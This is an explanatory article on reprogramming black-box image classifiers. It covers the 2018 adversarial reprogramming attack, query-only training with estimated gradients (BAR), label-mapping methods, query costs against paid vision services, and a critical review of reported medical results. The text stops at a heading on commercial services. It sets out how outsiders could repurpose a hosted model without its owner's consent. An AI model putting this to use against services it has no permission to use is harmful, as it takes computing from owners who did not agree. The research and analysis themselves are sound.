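# Reprogramming black-box machine learning models: how it works with little data and money, and what it puts at risk

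## What does it mean to reprogram a model you cannot see inside?

Model reprogramming makes a trained machine-learning model perform a new task without changing the model itself. The reprogrammer adds one learned pattern (the program) to every input and interprets the model's outputs as answers to the new task. Three researchers at Google Brain introduced the technique in 2018 as a kind of attack, in which outsiders use a model for purposes its owner never intended. Later researchers adopted it as an inexpensive way to reuse large models, and extended it to models that outsiders can only query. The attack and the later reuse work in much the same way and differ mainly in whether the model's owner has agreed.

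### Classifiers, and the usual ways of reusing or fooling them

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each of the categories, or classes, in its training data. A higher score means more confidence, and the model's answer is the class with the highest score. Many of the image classifiers in this research were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so they return 1,000 scores. These are usually scaled to sum to one so that they can be read as probabilities.

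Companies charge for the use of such models by the image. The customer sends a picture and gets labels back, while the model stays on the company's computers. A query is one input and the output returned for it. In an example from Google Cloud's *Label detection* guide, the labels returned for a street scene include "Street" with a score of 0.87, "Night" with 0.80 and "Alley" with 0.71. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists the first 1,000 images each month as free and the next several million at $1.50 per thousand.

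A model's computation depends on its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are, and a gradient, which shows how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each weight changes slightly. Computing an exact gradient means working backwards through the model from output to input (backpropagation), which requires access to the weights.

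A model trained on one task, the source task, has usually learned something useful for another, the target task. Reusing that knowledge is called transfer learning. The most common form is fine-tuning, in which someone replaces the trained model's last layer so that the outputs match the new classes, then continues training on target-task examples, which changes some or all of the weights. *Transfer Learning without Knowing* (Tsai, Chen and Ho, 2020), the paper that brought reprogramming to commercial image classifiers, calls fine-tuning a white-box method because it requires full knowledge and control of the model.

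Adversarial examples apply the same mathematics to the input. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how to change each pixel so that the model makes a mistake, often altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Some alterations work on many pictures. One well-known "adversarial patch" made models answer "toaster" whenever it was in view. By 2018, researchers knew that a single fixed pattern could override a classifier's usual answer, but they had used this only to produce errors.

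### Transform, run, translate

Reprogramming has three steps. The reprogrammer transforms the target-task input into something the model accepts, runs the unchanged model on it, and translates the output into an answer to the new task. Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a survey of the field, write this as a composition of functions, which in simplified form is

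f′(x) = O( f( I(x) ) )

where I is the input transformation, f the frozen model and O the output translation. Anything the reprogrammer learns from data sits in I or O. In the simplest designs O is a label mapping, a rule that assigns one or more of the model's original classes to each class of the target task, and all the learning happens in I.

The source and target tasks need not resemble each other, but their formats have to fit. In *Model Reprogramming*, an earlier overview, Chen (2022) requires that the target input be no larger than the source input and that the target task have no more classes than the source task. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) got around the limit on classes by learning a small linear layer that converts the model's class probabilities into scores for a longer list of target classes. They also showed that the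 inputs can be a different type of data, by making image classifiers sort text and DNA sequences. To do this, they learned a small square of pixels for each word or symbol and tiled the squares into a picture.

Unlike fine-tuning, reprogramming leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the number of values it has to learn depends on the size of the input and output, and hardly at all on the size of the model. Ye and colleagues compared the two approaches on a vision model adapted to satellite images and found that reprogramming had fewer trainable values than most versions of fine-tuning. Chen acknowledges that fine-tuning only the last layer can require about as few.

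Typing an instruction to a chatbot also gets new behaviour from an unchanged model, and Ye and colleagues treat written prompts and reprogramming as members of one family, but the differences matter in practice. A person writes a prompt in ordinary language, and it works because the model has learned to continue or follow text. A program is a block of numbers that an optimisation procedure finds from labelled examples. It generally means nothing to a human reader, and it works even on models that handle no language. Prompt tuning lies between the two. Its numbers are also learned, but they go into the model's internal representation of the input (its embedding), which customers of a paid service normally cannot reach. Papers on images often call the program a "visual prompt", which makes these methods harder to tell apart.

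### The 2018 experiments

The original demonstration is in Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They took six classifiers trained on ImageNet and placed a small target-task image in the centre of a large picture of the size each model expected. The surrounding pixels were the program. They defined it as

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

Here W is an array of adjustable numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel of the large picture. M is a mask of the same size, with 0 where the small image goes and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplying the two arrays entry by entry. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, the range of pixel values the models accept. Since tanh(0) = 0, the program adds nothing in the centre and leaves the small image unchanged. The method also works without the mask, which Elsayed and colleagues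 used to make the pictures easier to interpret.

The full input is X_adv = X̃ + P, where X̃ is the small image padded to full size. The same P goes onto every image.

The label mapping was fixed in advance and deliberately arbitrary: the first ten ImageNet classes stood for the ten classes of the new task. To find W, they minimised

−log Pr( h(y) | X_adv ) + λ‖W‖²

Here y is the correct target-task answer, h(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for it, and Pr is the probability the model assigns to that label. The second term, with a small constant λ, discourages extreme values of W, which reduces overfitting (fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones).

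Counting squares was the simplest task. Elsayed and colleagues generated images of 36 by 36 pixels, each containing between one and ten white squares placed at random on a grid of 16 positions. They put each image in the middle of a 299-by-299-pixel picture, and the program was the wide frame of coloured noise around it. The third ImageNet class, "white shark", stood for three squares, and the tenth, "ostrich", stood for ten.

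Suppose the image holds three squares, and the model at first gives "white shark" a probability of one in a thousand. The first term of the loss is then about 6.9. It falls to 0.7 if changes to the frame raise that probability to a half, and to 0.01 at 99 per cent. Training repeats this over many images with different counts, adjusting each pixel of the frame to lower the loss. For the Inception V3 model, it ran for 100,000 steps of 200 images each. The same frame then makes the model output "white shark" for three squares and "ostrich" for ten.

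They then did the same with two standard benchmarks: MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. They also tested MNIST digits with the pixels scrambled, so that the images no longer showed anything recognisable. The accuracies below are in per cent, and the benchmark figures are for test images held back from training.

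| Model | Counting squares | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 69.11 | 97.09 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 66.83 | 97.15 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 67.19 | 96.83 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 62.10 | 96.91 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 63.01 | 96.78 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 58.58 | 97.17 |

On MNIST, accuracy was almost the same on training images as on test images (97.81 against 97.53 per cent for Inception V3), which rules out memorisation. Four of the six models did slightly better when the digits' pixels were shuffled, although one would expect models trained on photographs to do worse once the digits lose their shape. The program therefore does not rely on a likeness between digits and photographs. The models' original training still matters, since most networks with random weights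 were far harder to reprogram.

As classifiers, these reprogrammed models are less impressive than the counting figures suggest. MNIST is an easy benchmark, and the CIFAR-10 results are moderate. Elsayed and colleagues put the latter near what a fully connected network, which has no special structure for images, can reach. The experiments show that reprogramming is possible but give little reason to prefer it to training a small model. They also used plenty of data, since MNIST has 60,000 training images and a generator produced the square-counting images. Tsai and colleagues later pointed out that the 2018 work did not examine how reprogramming performs when data is scarce.

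Reprogramming to MNIST still worked, though less accurately, when the program was only a narrow frame around the digit or when its pixel values were so close to zero that a person could barely see it. Elsayed and colleagues also shuffled the digit's pixels, reduced the pixel values of both digit and program to a small fraction of the normal range, and added the result to an ordinary ImageNet photograph. The photograph looked nearly unchanged, and the model still classified the hidden digits, again with lower accuracy.

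All this resembles an adversarial example, and the method descends from one. But an adversarial example aims at a wrong answer, or at one particular answer chosen beforehand. A program has to produce a different, correct answer for each new input, and the reprogrammer does not know those answers when adding it. That is a harder demand, as a short argument in the 2018 paper makes clear. Take a purely linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Give it an input made of two parts, the data x and the program θ, with weights v and u. Its output is

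v·x + u·θ

In a linear model, the program's contribution, u·θ, is the same whatever the data. It can push the model towards one class for every input, which is enough to cause errors, but it cannot change how the model treats the data x. Reprogramming therefore depends on nonlinear interactions between program and data, which are abundant in deep networks. A program can also cover most of the picture, whereas an attacker who wants to go unnoticed keeps the alteration small.

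The 2018 method needed white-box access to train a program. Every training step sent a gradient back through the model to the pixels of the frame, and computing that gradient requires the model's weights. Running a finished program does not require them. The reprogrammer adds P to an image, submits it and looks up what the returned label stands for, all of which an ordinary customer could do. Elsayed and colleagues were thinking of cloud services when they warned of stolen computing power, but their method could create a program only for a model whose weights the attacker already had.

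### Levels of access

How much a reprogrammer can do depends on what comes back from the model. Four levels cover most cases.

| What the reprogrammer can obtain | What it makes possible | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact gradients; fine-tuning | White-box |
| Internal features or embeddings | Inserting learned values partway through; training a small classifier on the features | Grey-box |
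| Confidence scores | Measuring the loss of any program by trying it | Black-box |
| Top label only | Counting right and wrong answers | Black-box |

A black-box model is one that people can use only by sending inputs and reading outputs, which may be scores or just a label. A score shows whether a small change to the program helped a little, but a label usually stays the same after such a change, so it doesn't show whether the program improved. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) studied the label-only case early, with text classifiers, in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, although they assumed that the attacker knew the model's vocabulary.

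Authors disagree on where to draw these lines. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine methods for adapting models offered as a service and finds that five need embeddings or internal features, even though one of the five has "black-box tuning" in its title. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and counts a method as grey-box if it needs logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Owners often withhold logits because sharing them makes a model easier to copy.

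Research on auditing AI systems draws the boundary of black-box access differently again. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) lists sampling probabilities under grey-box access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) does the same with log-probabilities. That is reasonable for a language model, where the probabilities are an extra alongside the text, but an image classifier's scores are part of what the customer pays for. Research on privacy attacks is closer to the usage in reprogramming. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022) defines black-box access to allow either a confidence for each label or the top label alone.

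Real services do not always match a row of the table. Zhang, Niu and colleagues write that most commercial interfaces return a full probability distribution, and they include Google's vision service among those they considered. But the sample response in Google Cloud's guide is a list of labels with scores that add up to far more than one, so the scores are not a probability distribution. The service also returns at most ten labels by default, so someone reprogramming it gets scores only for the labels returned.

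### Why someone with little data and money would want this

According to Chen, reprogramming is attractive when no good pretrained model exists for the target field, labelled data are scarce, or the development budget is small. Medicine often meets all three conditions. Tsai and colleagues observe that collecting more medical data can involve clinical trials, expert annotation and private records. A deep network trained from scratch on a few hundred scans will usually perform poorly. The natural remedy is to fine-tune a model already trained on millions of images, but this requires having the model itself.

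People who want to reprogram a model often cannot run it on their own computers. The owner may offer it only through an interface, and even a downloadable model may be too big for their hardware. White-box reprogramming still requires a lot of computation, even though it learns relatively few values. The frame in the square-counting task has about 264,000 adjustable values, roughly one per cent of the number of weights in Inception V3, but each training step runs the whole network forwards and backwards. Elsayed and colleagues spread that work over four to eight graphics processors. In black-box reprogramming, the owner's computers run the model, so the reprogrammer needs little more than a laptop and an account. The method can also reprogram commercial models whose weights no one outside the company can get.

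Whether reprogramming a hidden model is worthwhile depends on whether it is much better than any model the reprogrammer could download for free, and on how much the queries cost. Training the square-counting program for Inception V3 took about 20 million passes through the model. At Google's list prices, sending that many images in a single month would cost about $22,500, and the reprogrammer would get scores but no gradients.

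## How is a program learned from queries alone?

Without gradients, the reprogrammer has to try changes to the program and see whether the loss falls, an approach called zeroth-order optimisation. Tsai and colleagues turned this into a training procedure called black-box adversarial reprogramming (BAR). It keeps the form of the 2018 program but estimates the gradient from the scores the model returns. BAR also has a more elaborate label mapping than the 2018 method, and later experiments suggest that the mapping accounts for a good deal of the accuracy.

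### One training step

One task in the BAR paper is to recognise autism from brain scans. Each example is a 200-by-200 picture showing how strongly activity in different regions of one person's brain is correlated. An ImageNet classifier has to sort these pictures into two classes, people with autism and people without. One training step goes as follows.

1. Embed the sample. The reprogrammer places brain picture i in the centre of a blank 299-by-299 picture, X_i.
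2. Add the program, P = tanh(W ⊙ M), with W again as the adjustable numbers.
3. Query the model with X_i + P and record its scores, F(X_i + P).
4. Map the labels, by combining the scores of the ImageNet classes that stand for "autism" and those of the classes that stand for "no autism".
5. Compute the loss by comparing the result with the known answers for a batch of 20 examples. Call this number f(W).
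6. Estimate the gradient. The reprogrammer changes W slightly in a random direction, repeats steps 2 to 5 on the same batch, and notes how much the loss changed. This happens q times, with a new direction each time.
7. Update W by moving it against the estimated gradient, then start again with the next batch.

### Estimating a gradient from loss values

The estimate in step 6 is an average over the q directions, ḡ = (g₁ + … + g_q)/q, where each term is

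g_j = b · [f(W + βU_j) − f(W)]/β · U_j

U_j is a random direction with as many entries as W. The reprogrammer draws each entry from a normal distribution, then divides them all by the Euclidean length of the list, which gives U_j a length of one and makes every direction equally likely. The smoothing parameter β is the distance moved in that direction. The fraction is the average slope of the loss over that distance, and multiplying it by U_j gives a direction in which to change W. The constant b sets the overall scale.

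Suppose the program had only two parameters, with b = 2 and β = 0.01, and the loss at the current W is 0.700. Moving 0.01 along the first axis, U₁ = (1, 0), gives a loss of 0.698. Moving 0.01 along the second, U₂ = (0, 1), gives 0.701. Then

g₁ = 2 · (0.698 − 0.700)/0.01 · (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0)

g₂ = 2 · (0.701 − 0.700)/0.01 · (0, 1) = (0, 0.2)

and their average is ḡ = (−0.2, 0.1). The loss falls as the first parameter grows and rises with the second, so the update should raise the first and lower the second. With a step size of 0.5,

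W_new = W − 0.5 · (−0.2, 0.1) = W + (0.1, −0.05)

If the slopes stay the same over that distance, the loss drops by 0.025, to 0.675.

Two perpendicular directions cover all of a two-dimensional space, so this estimate is about as good as an exact gradient. A real program has too many parameters to test one by one. The frame around the brain picture has 148,203 adjustable values, and measuring the slope along each of them would take nearly three million queries for a single update on 20 examples, or about $4,400 at Google's list price. BAR instead uses a few dozen random directions, which makes the estimate less accurate.

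The size of the error follows from the formula. Let d be the number of parameters and ∇f the true gradient, and suppose β is small enough for the measured slope to equal the true one, ∇f·U. With b = d, the value Tsai and colleagues chose, one estimate is d(∇f·U)U. Its average over all possible directions is exactly ∇f, which is the reason for choosing b = d. But a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given line. On average the squared slope is only |∇f|²/d, so the squared length of one estimate is d² · |∇f|²/d = d|∇f|². Taking away the correct part leaves (d − 1)|∇f|², and averaging q independent estimates divides this by q:

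expected squared error = (d − 1)/q · |∇f|²

With two parameters and two random directions, the error in the gradient estimate is typically about 0.7 times as long as the gradient. With 148,203 parameters and the 25 directions used for the autism task, it is about 77 times as long, so nearly all of each update is error. Training can still make progress because the error points in a different direction each time and tends to cancel out, while the useful part of the updates accumulates. However, the steps have to be small, and the reprogrammer needs many of them. Doubling the number of parameters requires about twice as many directions for an equally good estimate, which is why later methods shrink the program or improve the estimator.

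A smaller β brings the measured slope closer to the true one, but it also makes the change in the scores harder to detect. Suppose the loss in the two-parameter example came from a single image, as minus the logarithm of its score for the right class. Losses of 0.700, 0.698 and 0.701 would then correspond to scores of 0.4966, 0.4976 and 0.4961. A service that rounded scores to two decimals would return 0.50 all three times, and the estimated gradient would be zero. Tsai and colleagues use a β of 0.01, which they describe as being of the order of 1/d, although for a picture with about 268,000 pixel values 1/d is nearer 0.000004.

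### Counting the queries

For each example in a batch, the reprogrammer needs one query to measure f(W) and one more for each of the q altered programs. The total for a training run is

queries = iterations × batch size × (q + 1)

With batches of 20 and q = 25, each update takes 520 queries. Training can be short. In one run in the BAR paper, on a model hosted on Microsoft's Custom Vision service, Tsai and colleagues used 930 training examples, set q to 10 and reported 10,230 queries. That is exactly 930 × 11, so the run used each example once, in about 47 updates, whereas the 2018 square-counting program took 100,000. The formula doesn't count any earlier runs used to find a good step size, or the one query the finished program needs for every new input.

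To test how q affects accuracy, the researchers reprogrammed a ResNet 50 classifier for three medical tasks: autism, diabetic eye disease and skin lesions. Accuracy was low at q = 15, rose as q increased and then levelled off. For their main results, they set q to 25 for autism, 55 for diabetic eye disease and 65 for skin lesions. Each update costs about two and a half times as much at q = 65 as at q = 25, so on a fixed budget, a larger q means better but fewer updates.

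### Mapping several source labels to one target label

The 2018 experiments paired each target class with a single ImageNet class. BAR gives each target class a group of m source classes and averages their scores. If S is the group that stands for target class j, the score for j is

h_j = (1/|S|) · Σ F_s, summed over the labels s in S

where |S| is the number of labels in the group and F_s the model's score for label s. In the paper's example, the ImageNet classes "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" together stand for autism. If the model gives them 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06, the score for autism is 0.16. The program then has several ways to produce a right answer, since a high score for any fish in the group will help. Tsai and colleagues used five source labels per class for autism and ten for the other two tasks. For a given q, they found that larger groups improved accuracy.

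That leaves the choice of which source labels go with which class, and researchers have developed a series of methods for it.

**Random mapping** assigns each target class an unused source label, or m of them, before training begins. It requires no queries and does not use the data.

**Frequency mapping** matches source labels to target classes before a program is learned. The reprogrammer sends the training examples through the model and counts how often each target class receives each source label. The pair with the highest count is matched first. In the one-to-one version, that label and class are then removed, and the process repeats with the highest remaining count. BAR's version continues until every target class has m labels. On the three medical tasks, frequency mapping raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points over random mapping, and training converged faster. It takes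 one query per training example. Tsai and colleagues used random mapping on commercial services to save those queries, but with 930 examples the saving was small compared with runs of 10,000 or 20,000 queries.

**Iterative mapping** repeats the count during training. As the program changes, the model assigns different labels to the same examples, so a mapping fixed at the start goes out of date. In *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022) therefore recompute the mapping in each round and then adjust the program to suit it.

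**Bayesian-guided mapping** drops the one-to-one rule. Every source label contributes to every target class, with a weight that depends on how often the two occurred together. In *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out that greedy pairing can leave a class with a poor match. When they reused an ImageNet model for CIFAR-10, the best source label for "automobile" was "moving van", but "truck" had already taken it. *Visual Prompting via Partial Optimal Transport* (2024) instead treats the mapping as an optimal-transport problem, which aims to match two whole sets with the least total mismatch.

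An example in their paper uses four training images, three of dogs and one of a cat. The model labels two of the dogs "cocker spaniel", the third "English springer" and the cat "Egyptian cat". For each source label, the reprogrammer counts the images of a given class that received that label, then divides by the label's total count plus a smoothing constant, which Cai and colleagues set to 1. For "dog", this gives "cocker spaniel" a weight of 2/3 and "English springer" 1/2. The reprogrammer then rescales the weights for each class to sum to 1, so the two "dog" weights become 0.57 and 0.43, and "Egyptian cat" has a weight of 1 for "cat".

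Suppose a new picture of a dog gets 0.20 for "cocker spaniel", 0.55 for "English springer" and 0.25 for "Egyptian cat". One-to-one mapping pairs "dog" with "cocker spaniel" alone, so "dog" scores 0.20, "cat" scores 0.25, and the answer is wrongly "cat". With the Bayesian weights, "dog" scores 0.57 × 0.20 + 0.43 × 0.55 = 0.35, so the answer is "dog".

A refined version, BLM+, adds up the probabilities of the K highest-ranked labels for each image instead of counting only the top label, with K set at 15 per cent of the number of target classes.

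Cai and colleagues compared these methods on twelve image datasets, with the program forming a frame around each picture. They used two pretrained models, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNeXt-101. They also tested a linear layer that learns its weights by gradient descent. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Label mapping | ResNet-18 | ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.2 | not tested |
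| Frequency | 37.2 | 47.6 |
| Iterative | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| Bayesian, top label | 45.3 | 53.2 |
| Bayesian, top K labels (BLM+) | 46.7 | 53.8 |
| Learned linear layer | 56.3 | 71.9 |

The gains vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On photographs of cat and dog breeds, frequency mapping raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 9.3 to 62.9 per cent, an expected result because the model already distinguishes many breeds. On house numbers, it made almost no difference (73.5 against 73.1 per cent). The Bayesian methods gained most on tasks with many classes and little or nothing on those with ten, so they may help less with medical tasks that have two to seven classes.

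All the programs in this comparison were trained with exact gradients for 200 passes through the data. With 930 examples and q = 25, the same schedule would take BAR 4.8 million queries. The gains may differ when the program barely has time to change. The mappings still suit a black-box model well. BAR already measures the scores of every training example under the current program, so the counts for iterative or Bayesian mapping need no further queries. A linear layer is also easy to train because it is applied to the returned scores on the reprogrammer's side, where exact gradients are available.

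Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Reprogram Once*, asked how far the output side could go without any training of the program. They leave the program at its starting value, send each training image through the model once and record the full list of scores, z. For each target class c they compute the average list μ_c and the class's share of the examples, π_c. They also compute one matrix for all the classes together, the covariance Σ, which describes how the scores vary within a class. A new image goes to the class with the highest value of

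z·Σ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_c·Σ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

This is linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from 1936. It gives more weight to scores that differ between classes and less to those that vary within them. With 1,000 source labels, Σ has about half a million distinct entries, too many to estimate well from a small dataset. Li and colleagues therefore blend Σ with a much simpler matrix and use held-out examples to decide how much of each to use.

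On the same twelve datasets, with the program laid over the whole image, the method averaged 69.1 per cent accuracy on ResNet-18. BLM+ reached 50.7 and the learned linear layer 60.8, both after 200 rounds of program training. With a frame, the lead over BLM+ was similar, 68.6 to 46.7, but part of that lead may come from a different way of resizing the images. These tests used full training sets, but Li and colleagues also tested the method with only sixteen examples of each class on CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a piece of text. Averaged over four versions of CLIP, the method reached 77.2 per cent, compared with 71.4 for the best earlier method.

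The results cast doubt on how much the program contributes to tasks like these, since the method needs only one query per training image, while BAR needs q + 1 in every pass. House numbers and traffic signs were exceptions. On house numbers, the one-pass method got 60.6 per cent, well below the 79.2 per cent of the simpler Bayesian mapping with a trained program. Twenty rounds of program training, again with exact gradients, then raised the one-pass method's accuracy to 84.7 per cent. Traffic signs showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Both tasks are very different from recognising the everyday objects in ImageNet, and the program does seem to be needed for them. Brain scans differ from ImageNet at least as much, but none of the twelve datasets is medical.

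### The focal loss

The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the score for the right class. BAR uses a variant called the focal loss, which comes from research on detecting objects in images. For one example whose correct class is j, it is

−ω_j (1 − h_j)^γ log h_j

The weight ω_j is one divided by the number of training examples in class j, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The factor (1 − h_j)^γ, with γ = 2, reduces the loss on examples the model already gets right with high confidence. If one example has a score of 0.9 for the right class and another has 0.2, the second contributes about 15 times as much to the loss as the first under cross-entropy, and nearly 1,000 times as much with the focal factor. Training therefore concentrates on the difficult cases.

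In Tsai and colleagues' comparison, the focal loss improved BAR's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points but sometimes improved white-box reprogramming only marginally. They suggest that the loss suits reprogramming because it helps distinguish the embedded sample (the foreground) from the program (the background). That would apply equally to white-box training, so it does not explain the difference in gains.

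The model's scores sum to one, so the average over a group of ten labels can never exceed 0.1, and the focal factor always lies between 0.81 and 1. With groups of five, it lies between 0.64 and 1. The published formula does not rescale the averages first, so the factor can hardly separate easy examples from difficult ones. The class weights might account for some of the improvement, but not on the autism data, where the two classes are nearly the same size. The measured gain still lacks a good explanation.

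### When the service returns only a top label

A small change in the program rarely changes the top label, so the measured slope is usually zero. Occasionally one answer flips, which in a batch of 20 changes the error rate by 0.05. Dividing by β = 0.01 then gives a slope of 5, far too large compared with the slopes of −0.2 and 0.1 in the worked example. A larger β would smooth the estimate but make the slope cruder, while a bigger batch would smooth it but require more queries.

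A service that returns scores for its ten best labels falls in between. When none of the ten belongs to the right group, the reprogrammer has to substitute a small number for the missing score, and the loss is flat again until a label from that group enters the list.

Label mapping is less affected when the model returns only its top label. Random, frequency and iterative mapping need only that label, as does the simpler Bayesian method. The final step becomes a lookup table that gives the most likely target class for each source label. However, BLM+ and the one-pass method of Li and colleagues were designed to use the model's scores, which are unavailable in this case.

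Some information is lost for good, however. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) divides the error that no amount of data can remove from label-only reprogramming into two parts. The first arises when examples of different target classes receive the same source label, since no lookup table can then separate them. The second arises when the permitted mappings exclude the best one. This often happens with one-to-one mappings, because the best table may need to send several source labels to the same class.

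They demonstrated both on networks that recognise upright handwritten digits and return only the digit. The new task was to tell odd digits from even ones in images rotated by 90 degrees. The input transformation could rotate the image to any of four positions, and the mapping could assign each of the ten digits freely to "odd" or "even". With the rotation and the free mapping together, one network's error was under 1 per cent after only 50 examples. Without the rotation, the error was still 40 per cent after 3,200 examples. With the rotation but a mapping that could only split the digits at a single cut-off, such as 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, the error was 36 per cent.

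Ye, Chen and Liu tried every combination of transformation setting and lookup table to find the best one, without estimating gradients. A transformation with four settings needs only four queries per training image, because the reprogrammer can test every lookup table offline on the labels already collected. A frame with 148,203 adjustable values has far too many possible settings to search this way.

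## How well did it work with few examples and a few dollars?

Tsai and colleagues tested BAR on free ImageNet models, which they ran themselves and treated as black boxes, and on two paid services. On the free models, BAR came within three percentage points of white-box reprogramming and beat every network they fine-tuned. On the paid services, a training run cost between $3.72 and $31.68, but accuracy was lower. On the brain scans, though, a simpler, standard classifier that needs no pretrained network or queries does almost as well as BAR.

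### Three medical tasks

The autism data come from ABIDE, a public collection of brain scans from many research centres. Tsai and colleagues used scans from 1,034 people, 503 with autism and 531 without, and divided them into ten groups. They trained on nine groups, tested on the tenth (about 104 people), and repeated this until every group had been the test set.

The task for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, used 5,400 photographs of retinas from a public competition, 3,000 for training and 2,400 for testing. Each photograph has a grade from 0 (no disease) to 4. The skin-lesion task used images of seven types of lesion, 7,800 for training and 780 for testing, all shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

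On each network, the researchers compared BAR with white-box reprogramming, fine-tuning all the layers, and training from random weights. None of the methods used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the examples to the training set. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Network | From scratch | Fine-tuned | White-box reprogramming | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | ResNet 50 | 51.55 | 52.88 | 72.99 | 70.33 |
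| Autism | Inception V3 | 50.20 | 52.10 | 72.30 | 70.10 |
| Retinopathy | ResNet 50 | 73.44 | 76.63 | 80.48 | 79.33 |
| Retinopathy | Inception V3 | 72.10 | 74.20 | 76.42 | 74.33 |
| Retinopathy | DenseNet 121 | 67.22 | 71.29 | 75.22 | 72.33 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet 50 | 72.10 | 76.90 | 82.05 | 81.71 |
| Skin lesions | Inception V3 | 70.91 | 68.63 | 82.01 | 80.20 |
| Skin lesions | DenseNet 121 | 70.22 | 68.88 | 80.76 | 78.33 |

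BAR scored 0.3 to 2.9 points lower than the same method with exact gradients. Its lead over fine-tuning ranged from 0.1 points on retinopathy to 18 on autism, both with Inception V3. The two largest leads were on the autism task, where the fine-tuned networks barely beat the 51.4 per cent accuracy of answering "no autism" every time.

The training sets were small for deep learning, but even the smallest had more than 450 examples of each class. A face-recognition test in the paper's supplement used far fewer, with 15 training pictures for each of 50 people. BAR reached 98.3 per cent on ResNet 50, compared with 97.7 for fine-tuning and 95.9 for training from scratch. All three scores are so close to the maximum that the test gives little evidence about which method works best with scarce data.

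### What simple classifiers get from the same brain scans

Other results on the same collection contradict the suggestion from fine-tuning that 930 brain scans are too few to learn much from without reprogramming. *ASD-DiagNet* (Eslami, Mirjalili and colleagues, 2019) used scans from 1,035 people, the same division of the brain into 200 regions, and ten test groups. A support vector machine, a standard method that looks for the widest gap between two classes, reached 68.3 per cent when trained on the 19,900 distinct correlations in each scan. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reached 66.3 per cent.

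The BAR paper quotes 65.4 and 69.4 per cent as the state of the art, but leaves out two higher figures that appear alongside them, 70 and 70.3 per cent. Eslami and colleagues got 65.4 when they ran an earlier deep network, whose developers had reported 70. Their own network reached 69.4 without augmentation and 70.3 with it, the same as BAR.

BAR's lead over the support vector machine is therefore two points. The usual 95 per cent margin for an accuracy p measured on n people is

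1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n )

For p = 0.70 and n = 1,034, that is 2.8 points either way, so the lead could easily be chance.

Simple methods also did well in two papers from 2026. In *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding*, logistic regression, which multiplies each correlation by a learned weight and sums the results, scored at least 71 out of 100 on each of three performance measures. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* compares classifiers by how likely they are to rank a random person with autism above a random person without it. Logistic regression had the best average on ABIDE, at 0.724, and graph networks and transformers brought no consistent gain. These studies prepared and divided the scans differently, and Dong, Batalle and Deprez warn in *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2025) that such differences make direct comparison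 difficult. Still, simple models clearly learn something from about a thousand scans, while Tsai and colleagues' fine-tuned networks learned almost nothing.

Fine-tuning may have done poorly because of the training settings. Tsai and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for both fine-tuning and training from scratch, a hundredth of the usual default for their optimiser, and they do not describe a search for a better one. On skin lesions, two of their three fine-tuned networks did worse than the same networks trained from random weights, which is odd if pretraining helps. They also quote a published result of 78.65 per cent for a DenseNet fine-tuned with tailored augmentation, ten points above their own fine-tuned DenseNet and about level with BAR's 78.33. For retinopathy, the best published ResNet 50, also fine-tuned with augmentation, reached 81.36 per cent, two points more than BAR.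 The test images may not have been the same, but weak fine-tuning probably explains much of BAR's large leads over it.

### When one answer is usually right

Accuracy is hard to interpret when one class is much more common than the rest. Kaggle, the site that ran the retinopathy competition, released 35,126 training images, of which 25,810 are grade 0 (no disease). A classifier that labelled every image "no disease" would be 73.5 per cent accurate on this set.

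Tsai and colleagues do not give the share of each grade in their 5,400 images. If the shares match those in the full set, BAR on Inception V3 was less than a point better than always answering grade 0, BAR on DenseNet 121 was slightly worse, and BAR on ResNet 50 was about six points better. If they balanced the five grades, always answering grade 0 would score 20 per cent, and all three results would be impressive. An unbalanced subset seems more likely, because they mention rebalancing only for skin lesions, and a ResNet 50 trained from scratch scored 73.44 per cent, almost exactly the share of grade 0 in the full set.

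About 70 per cent of the skin-lesion images also belong to one type. Tsai and colleagues gave each type an equal share of the training set. They must have repeated many images to do this, because the six rarer types have only about 3,000 between them and equal shares required about 6,700. If the test set kept the original proportions, always choosing the most common type would score about 70 per cent. BAR scored well above that, at 78 to 82 per cent, and this is the most convincing of the three medical results.

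### The commercial services

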